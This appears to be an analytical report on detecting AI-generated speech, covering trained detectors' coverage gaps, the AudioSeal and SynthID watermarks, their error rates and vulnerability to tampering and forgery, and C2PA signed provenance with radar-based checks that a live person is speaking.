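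Berisha and colleagues regrouped this detector's results by the type of human speech and the year of the fakes. Errors were fairly low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, still modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024. They increased most for meetings, interviews and social media clips.

The gap between 8% and 64% is good evidence that averages hide weaknesses an attacker could use. The trend over time is weaker evidence for coverage debt. The detector's developers trained it on ASVspoof 2019 and resynthesised human speech, so the trend shows one old training set going out of date, but not whether a developer who kept collecting data would have fallen behind. The years also refer to the collections, not the generators in them. One of the 2024 collections, LlamaPartialSpoof, includes clips that are only partly synthetic, and detectors struggle with short edits whatever the generator's age.

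Berisha and colleagues also point to the jump in errors at the end of ASVspoof 2021, when the evaluation set introduced new attacks and conditions. Liu and colleagues found that unfamiliar human speech caused most of that jump. This fits the idea that detectors fail in conditions their training data didn't cover, but it doesn't support Berisha and colleagues' further claim that newer generators have erased the traces detectors use.

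### Does a detector need to see every combination?

The number of combinations matters only if a detector has to learn each one separately. If what it learns about a codec from one generator's clips also holds for another's, it needs far less data. In the example, ten well-chosen combinations cover every generator, codec, device and language at least once, and a new generator adds only one more.

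Berisha and colleagues reply that speech recognition works across conditions because the sounds and grammar of a language stay the same. They argue that the differences between human and synthetic speech vary so much between conditions that a detector can reuse little of what it learned. Their whole argument depends on this claim, but their experiment doesn't test it.

Other experiments suggest that detectors can generalise substantially to generators they were not trained on. In the AUDETER experiment, a detector trained on ten generators and vocoders had an EER below 2% on other systems. Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained on a balanced mix of codecs could recognise speech from NaturalSpeech 2 and a version of VALL-E, whose codecs were absent from training, although they had only 23 fakes from the first system and 14 from the second.

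*What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, 2026) compared 12 ways of describing a clip, using the same simple classifier for each, to find clues that hold up when the codec changes. Features from a large speech model worked best overall, but on unseen codecs the best clues came from what remains of a clip after the voice is removed. A detector that used this remainder had an EER on unseen codecs 60.9% lower than the best existing system Xu retrained.

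Two difficult conditions together can still hurt detection more than the sum of their separate effects. A detector built by He and colleagues identified 74% of replayed fakes when both the generator and the recording device were new to it. If the losses from each change had only added up, it would have identified 80%. The extra loss matters, but it is far too small to suggest that a detector must learn every combination from scratch.

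### Remedies and their limits

Developers use one-class training to try to avoid depending on known fakes. They fit a tight boundary around human speech and train the detector to treat anything outside it as suspicious, which should include speech from new generators. King reports that a 2025 detector of this type leads on the ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 tests, though its developers still used fakes in training.

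One-class detection helped little in Xiao and colleagues' tests. After training on ASVspoof 5, a one-class detector had an equal error rate of 31% on codec-based fakes, compared with 33% for a conventional detector. One-class detectors can also mistake unfamiliar human speech for fake speech, because they draw a tight boundary around the human speech they were trained on.

Self-supervised speech models have helped more, since features learned from human speech aren't tied to particular generators. Chen and colleagues trained AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 with and without such a model in front of it. Adding it cut the EER on codec-based fakes from 37.0% to 18.9%, which is still high. King warns that adjusting the speech model on known fakes can make its features too specific to those fakes. *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?* (Das, El Kheir and colleagues, 2026) found that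 none of the models it tested worked well on all four of speech, singing, music and environmental sound, and that performance depended strongly on the data each model had learned from.

Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of clips, can teach a detector to ignore a known kind of processing. Abdullah and colleagues trained their detector on each clip in its original form and after a neural codec, and penalised it for representing the two differently. The table gives EERs for this detector, the same design trained only on uncompressed clips, and two published detectors.

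| Detector | FoR, original clips | FoR, after neural codecs | Codec-based fakes from CodecFake+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS, trained without codec-processed speech | 10.2% | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| XLS-R-2B, trained to treat codec-processed speech as fake | 1.0% | 51.2% | 3.7% |
| Abdullah and colleagues' design, without augmentation | 11.4% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| Abdullah and colleagues' design, with augmentation | 2.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |

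The detector that was best at catching fakes from codec-based generators was worst on compressed recordings, and vice versa. Augmentation raised the error rate on uncompressed In-the-Wild clips from 8.3% to 18.0% but lowered it on another set of codec-based fakes from 29.4% to 23.1%, so the trade-off varies between datasets. Still, a detector that relies on codec traces will tend to lose accuracy when its developers train it to ignore them.

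Kim and colleagues instead adjusted the codec, DAC, so that compressed speech keeps the evidence AASIST relies on. At a very low bitrate of 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's EER fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. RawNet2's fell from 25.7% to 13.2%, although they hadn't used it to adjust the codec. This would help only if the makers of calling and social media apps adopted such a codec, and they have other priorities, such as sound quality and cost.

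More varied training data helps if developers choose it carefully. When Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a random mix from all 31 codecs, its EER was 50%, no better than guessing. They then balanced the data between two types of decoder, one that produces the waveform directly and one that first produces a description of its frequencies. The EER fell to 11.9%. Using four times as much balanced data lowered it only to 10.9%, and adding ASVspoof 5 to this larger set lowered it to 8.1%. The last figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3.3% to 23.2%, because results varied widely between generators.

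### Hard or impossible?

Berisha and colleagues also claim that even perfect training coverage would leave some errors. As generators improve and phone lines add noise and compression, some human and synthetic clips will become impossible to tell apart. The logic is sound, since no detector could do better than guess if a generator reproduced the full range of human speech exactly. But the argument doesn't establish how many errors would remain, and a detector that made one error in 10,000 would be extremely useful. Berisha and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly illustrates gaps in training, not overlap between human and synthetic speech.

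To estimate the overlap, researchers would need to train a detector on plenty of speech from the same generators and conditions as the test. The remaining errors would give a rough upper limit on how many are unavoidable. Hong, Jiang and colleagues came fairly close to this when they trained their Mandarin detector on degraded clips. Its EER on familiar generators stayed below 3% even in strong background noise, far lower than on unfamiliar ones. Most of its errors on unfamiliar generators therefore probably came from gaps in what it had learned, not from speech that no detector could recognise.

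## Does a watermark added by the generator work better than a trained detector?

A watermark works better than a trained detector on watermarked speech, as long as nobody has tampered with the recording. Trained detectors fail mainly because they depend on the flaws a particular generator leaves. A watermark reader avoids this problem by looking for a signal that the generator's maker chose. But it can't recognise speech from a generator that adds no watermark, and in late 2026 even companies that used the same watermarking technology couldn't always read one another's watermarks.

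### How AudioSeal hides and finds a mark

AudioSeal is an open-source speech watermark from researchers at Meta and two French laboratories. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained its two neural networks together. The embedder takes in a recording and produces a faint sound of the same length, which is the mark. Adding the two gives the marked recording:

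marked recording = original recording + mark

The watermark reader scores each of the 16,000 numbers that make up a second of sound in any recording. Scores range from near 0, where the watermark is probably absent at that instant, to near 1, where it is probably present.

Training balances two objectives. The first is to keep the mark inaudible, and it relies partly on a limit of human hearing called masking. People don't notice a quiet sound when a louder one fills the same frequencies at the same moment. For each frequency band and each short stretch of time, the training program therefore calculates

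excess = loudness of the mark − loudness of the speech

It then sums these values, giving the largest the most weight. The embedder learns to make the mark quieter where it would stand out and can leave it stronger under loud speech. Other penalties discourage a strong mark and any visible change in the spectrogram.

The second objective is detection. The penalty is −log(score) at an instant that carries the mark and −log(1 − score) at an unmarked instant. For a marked instant, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The program averages this penalty over the clip.

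To train the watermark detector to find where a mark starts and stops, San Roman and colleagues altered short stretches of each marked clip, usually by replacing them with the original recording, silence or sound from another clip. They also distorted the clips with noise, echo, filters, compression and changes of speed. The more errors a distortion caused, the more often they used it. The embedder trains together with the detector, so it learns to make marks that survive these changes.

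The reader averages its scores across the whole clip and reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5. The embedder can also hide a 16-bit number in the watermark, which allows 65,536 different labels. A company could use these labels to record which version of its model produced a clip.

### Why a new generator doesn't need a new reader

San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal on 4,500 hours of European Parliament speeches and no synthetic speech, so neither the network that embeds the watermark nor the one that reads it learned how generators work. The second network detects the embedded signal, which stays the same whatever produced the speech.

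AudioSeal, a watermarking method, was tested on Voicebox using the same task that had exposed the weakness of Meta's paired detector. That detector classified only 70% to 91% of clips correctly when the human recordings had also been through a vocoder. AudioSeal classified all of them correctly, because the re-vocoded human speech had vocoder traces but no watermark.

This was an easy test for a watermark. The marked clips had no further processing, and the watermark was compared with a small classifier from 2023, much weaker than the best detectors of 2026. But the test shows that a vocoder's traces don't interfere with reading the watermark. San Roman and colleagues report similar results on translated speech in four languages, AI-generated music and synthetic sound effects.

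A watermark could have prevented ElevenLabs's trouble detecting speech from Eleven v3, because a company that adds the same mark to each new model's output can read that mark from the day the model is released.

Watermark readers still need maintenance because new kinds of compression or editing may damage the mark. Developers have to test for these and sometimes retrain the reader. Changing the mark itself is harder. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, point out that a watermark permanently alters the recording and that nobody yet has a good way to update marks in audio already in circulation. A company that moved to a better watermark would have to keep its old reader running for older clips.

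### Error rates after ordinary processing

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 watermarked and 10,000 unwatermarked clips, each ten seconds long, under 15 conditions. They made most of the distortions stronger than those used in training.

| Processing before the test | Marked clips found | Unmarked clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% |
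| EnCodec, a neural codec | 98% | 1% |
| Average of all 15 conditions | 98% | 4% |
| Worst condition | 82% | 60% |

The EnCodec result is especially useful because neural codecs cause many trained detectors to label human speech as fake. Overall, AudioSeal classified 96% of clips correctly, compared with 85% for WavMark, an earlier learned watermark.

These figures are optimistic because San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each condition after seeing the results, whereas someone checking an unknown clip doesn't know how it has been processed. In another experiment, they used a stricter threshold that flagged 0.1% of unmarked clips. At that threshold, AudioSeal detected only 68.2% of marked clips on average across the same kinds of processing, and WavMark detected 58.4%. The clips were also shorter, at five seconds, which may have made detection harder.

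Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 are cloned and all 10 carry the watermark. With these stricter rates, the watermark reader would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 10 genuine callers, so about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Neural Defend's detector would do about as well with its error rates from ASVspoof 5, but far worse with those from social media clips. The tests used different audio, so they don't show which tool is more accurate, but they suggest that the best trained detectors can match a watermark on familiar material.

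Watermarks have a clearer advantage on short edits. When one second of a ten-second clip carried AudioSeal's watermark, the watermark reader located that second almost exactly, with an overlap of 0.99 out of 1. Neural Defend's detector caught only 4% of edited clips that were less than 10% synthetic.

A tool has to use the reader's detailed scores to get this benefit. If one second in ten is marked, the clip's average score is about 0.1, far below the default threshold of 0.5. A tool that reported only the average would label the clip unmarked.

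The hidden labels were less dependable than the mark. San Roman and colleagues describe AudioSeal as almost perfect at identifying which of 1,000 models produced a clip, but after the clips were processed, the reader identified the right model for only 59% of marked clips and mislabeled about 9% of the clips it detected. A company should be cautious about using such a label to accuse a customer.

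The watermark lowers sound quality slightly, if at all. Listeners rated watermarked speech 77 out of 100, with a margin of about 6 points, and the original speech 80. San Roman and colleagues call the two very close, while Serra and colleagues conclude that the watermarked speech is slightly but distinguishably worse.

### ElevenLabs adopts SynthID

ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its audio in June 2026, as Sood reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* (2026). Fletcher promised in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that all ElevenLabs audio would carry the watermark within weeks.

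ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a plan to extend the watermark from free text-to-speech and some paid features to every subscription, as well as to music, sound effects and dubbing, during July 2026. Audio made before June 2026 has no watermark. During the rollout, a fraudster with a paid subscription could still get unmarked speech from some features.

Full coverage would still leave a gap. Customers can also use other companies' models through ElevenLabs, and ElevenLabs generally doesn't mark their output.

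Fletcher describes the watermark as inaudible and able to survive trimming, compression and changes of speed. He also reports a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate in the company's own tests, but gives no numbers. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's public reader for SynthID has no published accuracy rates either. The 99.72% detection rate that Rijo cites from Google's researchers is for a version of the image watermark, so it doesn't show how well the audio one works.

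ElevenLabs' Audio Detector looks for a watermark and, if it finds none, runs the company's old classifier. It reports a match if either check is positive. The fallback helps with audio from before June 2026, but it also keeps the watermark from reducing the tool's false positive rate below the classifier's. The classifier's published precision and recall suggest that it wrongly flags about 0.8% of clips ElevenLabs didn't generate, assuming a balanced test. At that rate, 10,000 such clips would produce about 80 false matches even if the watermark check made no errors. Users would know how much weight to give a match if they could see which check produced it.

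### Shared technology, separate readers

By May 2026, Google had watermarked the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio with SynthID, according to PPC Land. In October it opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Users can upload a sound file and see which parts are watermarked.

The portal detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow. ElevenLabs was not on the portal's list in October, although Massin had named it as a SynthID partner in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

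ElevenLabs says its Audio Detector doesn't recognise SynthID marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI, and according to its documentation, no other platform can read ElevenLabs' marks. As of December 2026, someone with a suspicious voicemail would therefore need at least two watermark readers just to check for SynthID.

Serra and colleagues describe a worst case in which every company has its own watermark and everyone has to run every company's reader. That would be slow and produce more false positives. Five independent readers that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of clips would together wrongly flag about 0.5%. In the call-centre example, about 50 genuine callers would be flagged instead of 10.

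Neither public tool is designed to screen live calls. Users have to upload files, and Google's portal limits daily use and bans automated bulk checks. A bank would need a different arrangement with the companies that add the watermarks. In May 2026, Google previewed an API for detecting AI content that might eventually serve this purpose.

### Marks in openly released generators

ElevenLabs runs its models on its own computers, so its customers can't turn off the step that adds the watermark. The developer of an open generator has much less control. Resemble AI's Chatterbox adds its PerTh watermark after producing the speech, in published code, so a user who can edit that code can leave the step out. The same limit applies to the inaudible watermark Microsoft announced for VibeVoice, its open generator for long recordings and conversations, if users control the software that adds it.

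AudioSeal has the same limit. Serra and colleagues note that developers can apply it to finished audio without changing the generator, which makes it easy to adopt but also easy to omit. A developer could instead train the generator to produce marked speech directly. A user could still remove the mark by retraining the model or replacing its vocoder, but that would take more skill.

A trained detector has an advantage here because it doesn't need the user's cooperation. Speech from an unmarked copy of Chatterbox still has whatever traces the generator leaves. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, two detectors that hadn't been trained on Chatterbox had equal error rates of 7% and 9% on its speech. Those rates are too high for screening ordinary calls, but a watermark reader would find nothing in speech from an unmarked copy.

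Default watermarks in open generators are still worthwhile because many people will use the software unmodified, including some who later pass a clip on without saying where it came from. Serra and colleagues recall an old motto of the watermarking field, that its purpose is to "Keep Honest People Honest". It is reasonable to expect that of a watermark in Chatterbox, but the watermark offers little protection against a determined fraudster.

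### Tampering and forged marks

San Roman and colleagues found that AudioSeal's watermark is easier to defeat when attackers have the weights of the model that detects it. These attackers raised the detector's error rate by about 80 percentage points while the speech still sounded good. Attackers without the weights had to damage the sound considerably to have a large effect. The researchers therefore recommended keeping the weights secret.

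*Limitations of Watermarking AI-Generated Speech using AudioSeal* (Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College Cork, found that keeping the watermarking system secret wasn't enough to protect the watermark. The study used 1,600 marked and 1,600 unmarked clips of human speech. Before any tampering, AudioSeal told the marked clips from the unmarked ones perfectly. After tampering that required no access to the watermarking system and preserved the sound quality, about 62% of the marked clips fell below the default detection threshold.

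The tampering weakened the mark without erasing it. When Faziludeen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.15, the reader again distinguished every tampered clip from unmarked speech. A company could recover most of the lost detections by lowering the threshold if missed marks were its only problem.

But Faziludeen and colleagues also put forged watermarks on genuine speech. They got 22% of these clips above the default threshold without access to the watermark reader, and 60% when they could consult its scores. The scores of forged and tampered clips then overlapped, so lowering the threshold to catch more fakes would also flag more genuine recordings.

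A forged watermark can do a different kind of harm from a missed fake, because someone caught on a genuine recording could have a mark added to a copy and then dismiss the recording as AI-generated. Serra and colleagues observe that audio watermarks are usually tested against removal but not forgery. Fletcher claims that SynthID marks can't be copied onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate, which would be an important improvement if independent tests confirmed it.

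Faziludeen and colleagues estimated how these attacks would play out on a social media platform. When they assumed equal numbers of untouched genuine clips, genuine clips with forged marks, untouched marked clips and tampered marked clips, the equal error rate was 18.8%. It fell to 1.6% in a more realistic mix, where 94% of clips were untouched genuine speech and each of the other groups made up 2%.

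They consider even a 1.6% error rate unacceptable. They estimate that someone who watches 81 short videos a day would get about one false warning and miss about one deepfake every day. The figure for false warnings is right, but the figure for missed deepfakes is much too high. Only 4% of the clips in this mix are synthetic, so the person would see about three deepfakes a day and miss one about every 19 days.

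The 1.6% also depends on choosing the ideal threshold for this mix. With AudioSeal's default threshold, the separate results imply that the platform would miss about 31% of synthetic clips and flag about 0.5% of genuine ones, so missed fakes would be the larger problem. This assumes that someone has tampered with half of the synthetic clips, which is pessimistic for a whole platform but perhaps not for clips intended to deceive.

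The Cork study tested only AudioSeal, so its rates don't apply to SynthID or PerTh. But other watermarks probably share the weakness. Serra and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which both traditional and learned watermarks failed on altered speech. In one of them, every available audio watermark was vulnerable to a change that left the speech sounding intact. Serra and colleagues don't give the failure rates.

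The public can't check suspicious clips without access to a reader, but a reader that returns detailed scores helps forgers. Serra and colleagues suggest keeping the embedder private and publishing only the reader, but San Roman and colleagues' results suggest that publishing the reader is also risky. A website that accepts uploads and limits their number, as Google's does, is a sensible compromise because it lets the public check clips without giving attackers a copy of the reader to experiment on.

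### The European Commission's comparison

The European Commission published Serra and colleagues' study in May 2026, with studies on text and on images and video. According to *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), the studies were meant to inform a code of practice on marking. The researchers are independent, and their conclusions are not official Commission policy. Serra and colleagues compare four techniques.

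| Technique | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Holds a detailed record and reveals changes to it | Easily lost when someone converts or edits the file |
| Watermark | Stays in the sound through most ordinary processing | Vulnerable to tampering, and has no common standard |
| Fingerprinting | Reliably matches recordings in a database | Can't identify recordings outside the database |
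| Trained detector | Needs no mark or record from the maker | Often fails on new generators and altered audio |

Fingerprinting stores a compact description of a recording's sound so that a computer can find other copies of it. A company could fingerprint every clip its generator produces and later check whether a suspicious clip is among them. This would leave the audio unchanged and need no retraining for a new generator. But it would require a record of everything customers generate, and Serra and colleagues doubt that fingerprinting could cover the hundreds of billions of synthetic clips they expect across all companies.

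They conclude that no technique meets all the requirements of European law for marking AI-generated content, and they recommend using several together. They see strong potential in watermarks once common standards exist, but they call trained detectors experimental and suitable mainly for research.

That criticism of detectors is somewhat overstated for speech. Much of the evidence for it comes from detectors of AI-generated music, some of which failed completely on a codec they weren't trained on or after a change of pitch. The best speech detectors of 2026 do much better. Huang and colleagues' detector, for example, caught 96% of clips from nine commercial services. But it still missed almost a quarter of the English clips from one service, so the basic criticism applies to speech too.

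### What a missing mark proves

When a watermark reader finds no mark, the speech may be human, it may come from a generator that adds no mark or one the reader can't detect, or someone may have damaged the mark. Serra and colleagues explain that a failed detection doesn't show whether someone removed a mark or there never was one. This contradicts their summary table, which lists watermarks as revealing tampering "through failed detection".

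How much a missing mark should reassure a listener depends on how many fakes carry a mark that the reader knows. If false positives are rare, the calculation is

odds of a fake after the check = odds before × (1 − c × d)

Here c is the share of fakes that carry a watermark the reading software is designed to detect, and d is the share of those watermarks it does detect. Suppose 10% of the suspicious clips sent to a newsroom are fake and d is 98%.

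| Share of fakes with a known mark | Chance that a clip with no detected mark is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

The check is very informative if every fake has a known mark and almost useless if only one in ten does. Fraudsters can choose their generator, so the share of fakes with a known mark is probably lower among clips meant to deceive than among synthetic speech generally. Better watermark readers would make little difference. In the first row, a reader that found every mark would lower the chance only from 9.11% to 9.09%.

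A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's system generated or edited the marked stretch of audio, although someone could have forged the mark or the software that reads it could have reported a false positive. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, because people also use synthetic voices to make audiobooks, dub films and help people with speech impairments communicate.

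A watermark works better than a trained detector when a company runs the generator itself, marks all of its output and wants to know whether a clip came from its service. Watermarks also work better with output from new models and with short edits. For a clip of unknown origin, it is better to check for a watermark first and run a broadly trained detector if there is none. ElevenLabs' Audio Detector follows this order, but its second step covers only the company's own older models.

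## Can signed provenance show that a recording is genuine?

Signed provenance can show who vouches for a recording and that the file hasn't changed since they signed it. How confident a listener can be that the recording is genuine then depends on how trustworthy the signer and their equipment are. Detectors and AI watermarks help people find synthetic speech, while signed provenance lets honest speakers and newsrooms prove where their recordings came from. A new voice generator doesn't weaken this proof, because the check doesn't depend on how the speech sounds.

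### A Content Credential for an audio file

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. C2PA (2025) defines a Content Credential, also called a manifest, as a record of a file's history that is cryptographically bound to the file. Suppose a reporter records an interview with a mayor on a device that supports the standard.

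The recorder computes a hash of the audio, a short number calculated from all of its bytes. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The recorder then writes a list of statements, one of which contains the hash. According to C2PA's guidance, another must state whether the device created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For a new file, a code also gives the type of source, such as a generative AI model. The recorder puts hashes of all these statements in a summary called the claim, signs the claim with a private key, and attaches everything to the file along with a certificate that identifies the signer.

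C2PA recommends making a new manifest at significant events, such as an export from an editing program, because signing after every small change would take too much work. If the newsroom trims the interview and exports it, the program computes a new hash, lists the trim and includes the recorder's manifest as the source file's history.

Under the technical specification, C2PA (2026), a verification program finds the latest manifest, then checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then checks the statements and any source files. Finally, it recomputes the hash of the audio it received and compares it with the signed hash.

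Matching hashes aren't enough to show that a recording is genuine, because a forger can sign a file with a key they made themselves. In slides for a web standards body, C2PA (2024) therefore calls a file "valid" only if its hashes match and its signer is on one of the verifier's trust lists.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key signed the recording's provenance statements, and that nobody has since altered the statements or the audio. It doesn't prove that the speaker told the truth, or even that the voice is really theirs. Young, Vaughan and colleagues stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. Synthetic speech can also carry a valid credential that correctly gives an AI model as the source, so a listener who saw only a "verified" badge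 could mistake the speech for a real recording.

The recording equipment must also be trustworthy, because a compromised device can put a valid signature on forged audio. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera or recorder can't give high-confidence provenance unless its hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area that guards the signing process. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates have reflected how secure the signing device is.

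However, a high security rating does not guarantee that a signed file is genuine. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which had C2PA's highest security rating. An audio recorder that signed its files would depend on similar protection.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short paper based on a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Young and colleagues are more optimistic and think some claims about a file's origin can be verified with certainty under defined conditions. Buchanan's forgery came after both papers and supports the more cautious view, at least for a recording that could decide a trial. A signature is still useful for everyday purposes because it makes a newsroom much harder to impersonate.

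### Tying a recording to a live speaker

Even a secure recorder will sign a cloned voice if someone plays it through a loudspeaker next to the microphone. Cameras have a partial defense against the equivalent trick, which is to photograph a picture on a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution can check that the subject was three-dimensional.

In 2026, Mounir Ibrahim and Visar Berisha argued in the radio industry magazine RedTech that sound offers no equally reliable clue. This slightly overstates the case, since He and colleagues' detector could recognise some replayed speech. Both writers also have an interest in the matter. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells image verification. Berisha, who developed the coverage-debt argument against trained detectors, is chief executive of OriginStory, which is developing an alternative to them.

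OriginStory shared $35,000 with two other entries in the US Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge. According to the FTC, its team proposed using sensors already found in many devices to measure signals from the throat and mouth while a person speaks. The device would then embed the result in the audio as a watermark or signature.

The later prototype puts a radar sensor beside the microphone. The sensor measures heartbeat, breathing and the movement of the vocal folds and mouth, and software checks that these signals match the sound. Berisha told the student newspaper The State Press that the device might clip onto a computer monitor (*AI or human?*, 2025).

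The check confirms that a human is speaking, but ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024) reports that the signals don't distinguish one person from another. An impressionist imitating the mayor would therefore pass the check.

The OriginStory team has published limited test results. In a November 2025 Arizona State University interview, *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, Berisha reported "strong performance in controlled settings" but gave no error rates. The team had built its algorithms on data from about 100 people.

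An earlier paper by team members tested the underlying physics. For *A Speech Production Model for Radar*, Lenz, Rong and colleagues (2025) seated 66 people in a sound booth, 25 centimetres from a radar sensor. Each person held an "ah" for about five seconds and read eight sentences. The researchers removed the effect of the mouth and throat from the recorded speech to estimate how the vocal folds had moved. This estimate matched the radar signal significantly better than the unprocessed speech did. The result supports comparing the two signals, but the experiment included no fakes.

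A separate team in Shandong and Hong Kong did test a similar device against forgeries. For *VoxAnchor*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 21 volunteers with a microphone and a radar sensor, then paired the radar signal with altered or unrelated audio. The table gives some of the EERs.

| Test | EER |
|---|---|
| Matching audio and radar against random mismatches, at 25 cm | 1.7% |
| One word replaced with another by the same speaker | 4.7% |
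| Edited words, with loud background noise | 17.3% |
| Edited words, with the speaker 45 degrees off to the side | 20.9% |
| Edited words, with vigorous arm gestures | 22.8% |
| Edited words, with the speaker 1 metre away | Above 30% |

Three detectors that used only the sound had EERs of 33% to 36% on the replaced words, which is unsurprising because those words were real speech by the same person. The radar system also accepted fewer than 5% of recordings replayed through a loudspeaker and almost no synthetic speech, but accepted more than 97% of genuine speakers.

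These results suggest that a radar check could work for someone sitting at a desk. It would be much less reliable for a politician who gestures at a lectern with the recorder a metre away. Han and colleagues also assumed that attackers couldn't tamper with the radar, so the device would still need secure hardware.

### One clip, from recorder to messaging app

Suppose the mayor's interview starts out with a valid signature. A newsroom editor cuts it to one 40-second answer and saves that as an MP3. If the editing program supports C2PA, the new file carries a new manifest with the recorder's manifest inside it. If it doesn't, the MP3 has no signed link to the original recording. The newsroom can still sign the finished clip, since the standard lets a signer add a credential later, but listeners must then trust the newsroom's account of what happened before.

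If a reader downloads the clip and forwards it in a messaging app, the credential survives if the app sends the original file unchanged. If the app compresses the clip, the bytes change and the signed hash no longer matches, even if the app copies the manifest across. To preserve the chain of provenance, the app would have to check the old credential and sign a new one that records the compression. Playing the clip aloud and recording it on another phone produces a file with no provenance history.

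The mayor's real answer and a cloned one could both be small files with no credential by the time they reach a family group chat.

### Finding the record again

The newsroom can prepare for this loss by adding an inaudible watermark that contains an identification number and storing the signed manifest in a database under that number. Someone with a stripped copy could then read the number and look up the manifest. C2PA calls this a soft binding, as opposed to the hash, which is a hard binding. Young and colleagues consider the combination promising if the newsroom created and signed the manifest in a secure environment.

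But the recovered record describes the original file, and the hash can't confirm that a converted copy has the same words. A forger could change one word and leave the watermark in the rest of the clip, or copy the watermark onto a fake. The safest use of the record is therefore to find the newsroom's original and compare the copy with it.

A watermark's code also has to be long enough to make chance matches rare. *KeyBound* (2026) describes a watermark that ties a recording to one party, using a secret key and a registered 16-bit code. The verifier accepts a clip if it finds a mark and at least 14 of the 16 bits match, so a clip can still pass after some damage. But 137 of the 65,536 possible codes match any given code that closely, so a random code would pass about once in 478 tries. That may be acceptable for checking a clip against one party's code, such as that of a mayor's office. But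 a search of a database of 10,000 recordings with random codes would produce about 21 false matches.

A fingerprint can also lead back to the original recording. Young and colleagues recommend fingerprints for manual forensic work, but don't consider them reliable enough for high-confidence verification and warn that they are expensive at scale. A fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after a small edit, so a match alone wouldn't show that every word is the same. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) proposes a way to use a public key to check separate chunks of speech against fingerprints, which could help locate an edit.

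Each of these methods needs a database that stays online and that recipients know how to find. Young and colleagues call for more research on how to run such databases, including whether one central collection would work better than many separate ones.

### Cameras are ahead of microphones

C2PA's standard covers common audio formats. Its 2024 slides list MP3, WAV, FLAC and BWF (a version of WAV that broadcasters use), and version 2.3 added OGG Vorbis.

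Most products that sign at the moment of capture have been for pictures. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers only still images. In September, Apple announced signing for photographs on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026) welcomed this step in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* after more than a decade of campaigning for such features.

Ibrahim and Berisha say provenance is already used for still images and video, and call audio the "next chapter". The adopters they list include Pixel phones, Ring cameras, LinkedIn and YouTube, but no dedicated audio recorder, audio editor or messaging app. The mayor's clip would keep its full history only if all three supported provenance. OriginStory hopes to build its sensors into headsets, laptops and eventually phones, but its first prototypes are separate units for use with video-call software such as Zoom.

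### Privacy and recordings without a signature

A credential can include the time, date and location of a recording. That helps a newsroom check a clip, but it could expose a whistleblower who secretly recorded an employer. C2PA's guidance lets people remove individual statements from a credential. The new manifest records the removal, so recipients can tell that something is missing without learning what it was.

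Sensors that measure the body raise further privacy concerns. Arizona State University reports that raw biometric data never leaves the OriginStory device. But the claim that the signals can't distinguish individuals may not hold for the raw radar data, because Han and colleagues cite two other systems that verify speakers from throat vibrations. Privacy therefore depends on the device discarding data that could identify the speaker. Heartbeat and breathing data could also reveal information about a person's health.

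Some genuine speakers might fail the check. Lenz and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosed speech or breathing disorder, so their study doesn't show how well the method works for them. Someone who has lost their larynx has no vocal folds to measure, and someone who speaks through a synthetic voice would fail even when the words are their own.

The wider risk is that people will dismiss genuine recordings because they have no signature. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 suspicious clips, 100 of them are fake, and no fake has a valid signature. If 1% of the genuine clips are signed, about 10% of the unsigned clips are fake, almost the same as before the check. If 95% of the genuine clips are signed, only 45 genuine clips are unsigned, so 69% of the unsigned clips are fake. A missing signature would then be a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it would be unfair to the 45 people whose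 phones or messaging apps didn't support the standard.

Gregory and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building verification tools about 15 years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Witnesses there may be among the last to get phones that sign recordings, or may have good reason to turn signing off.

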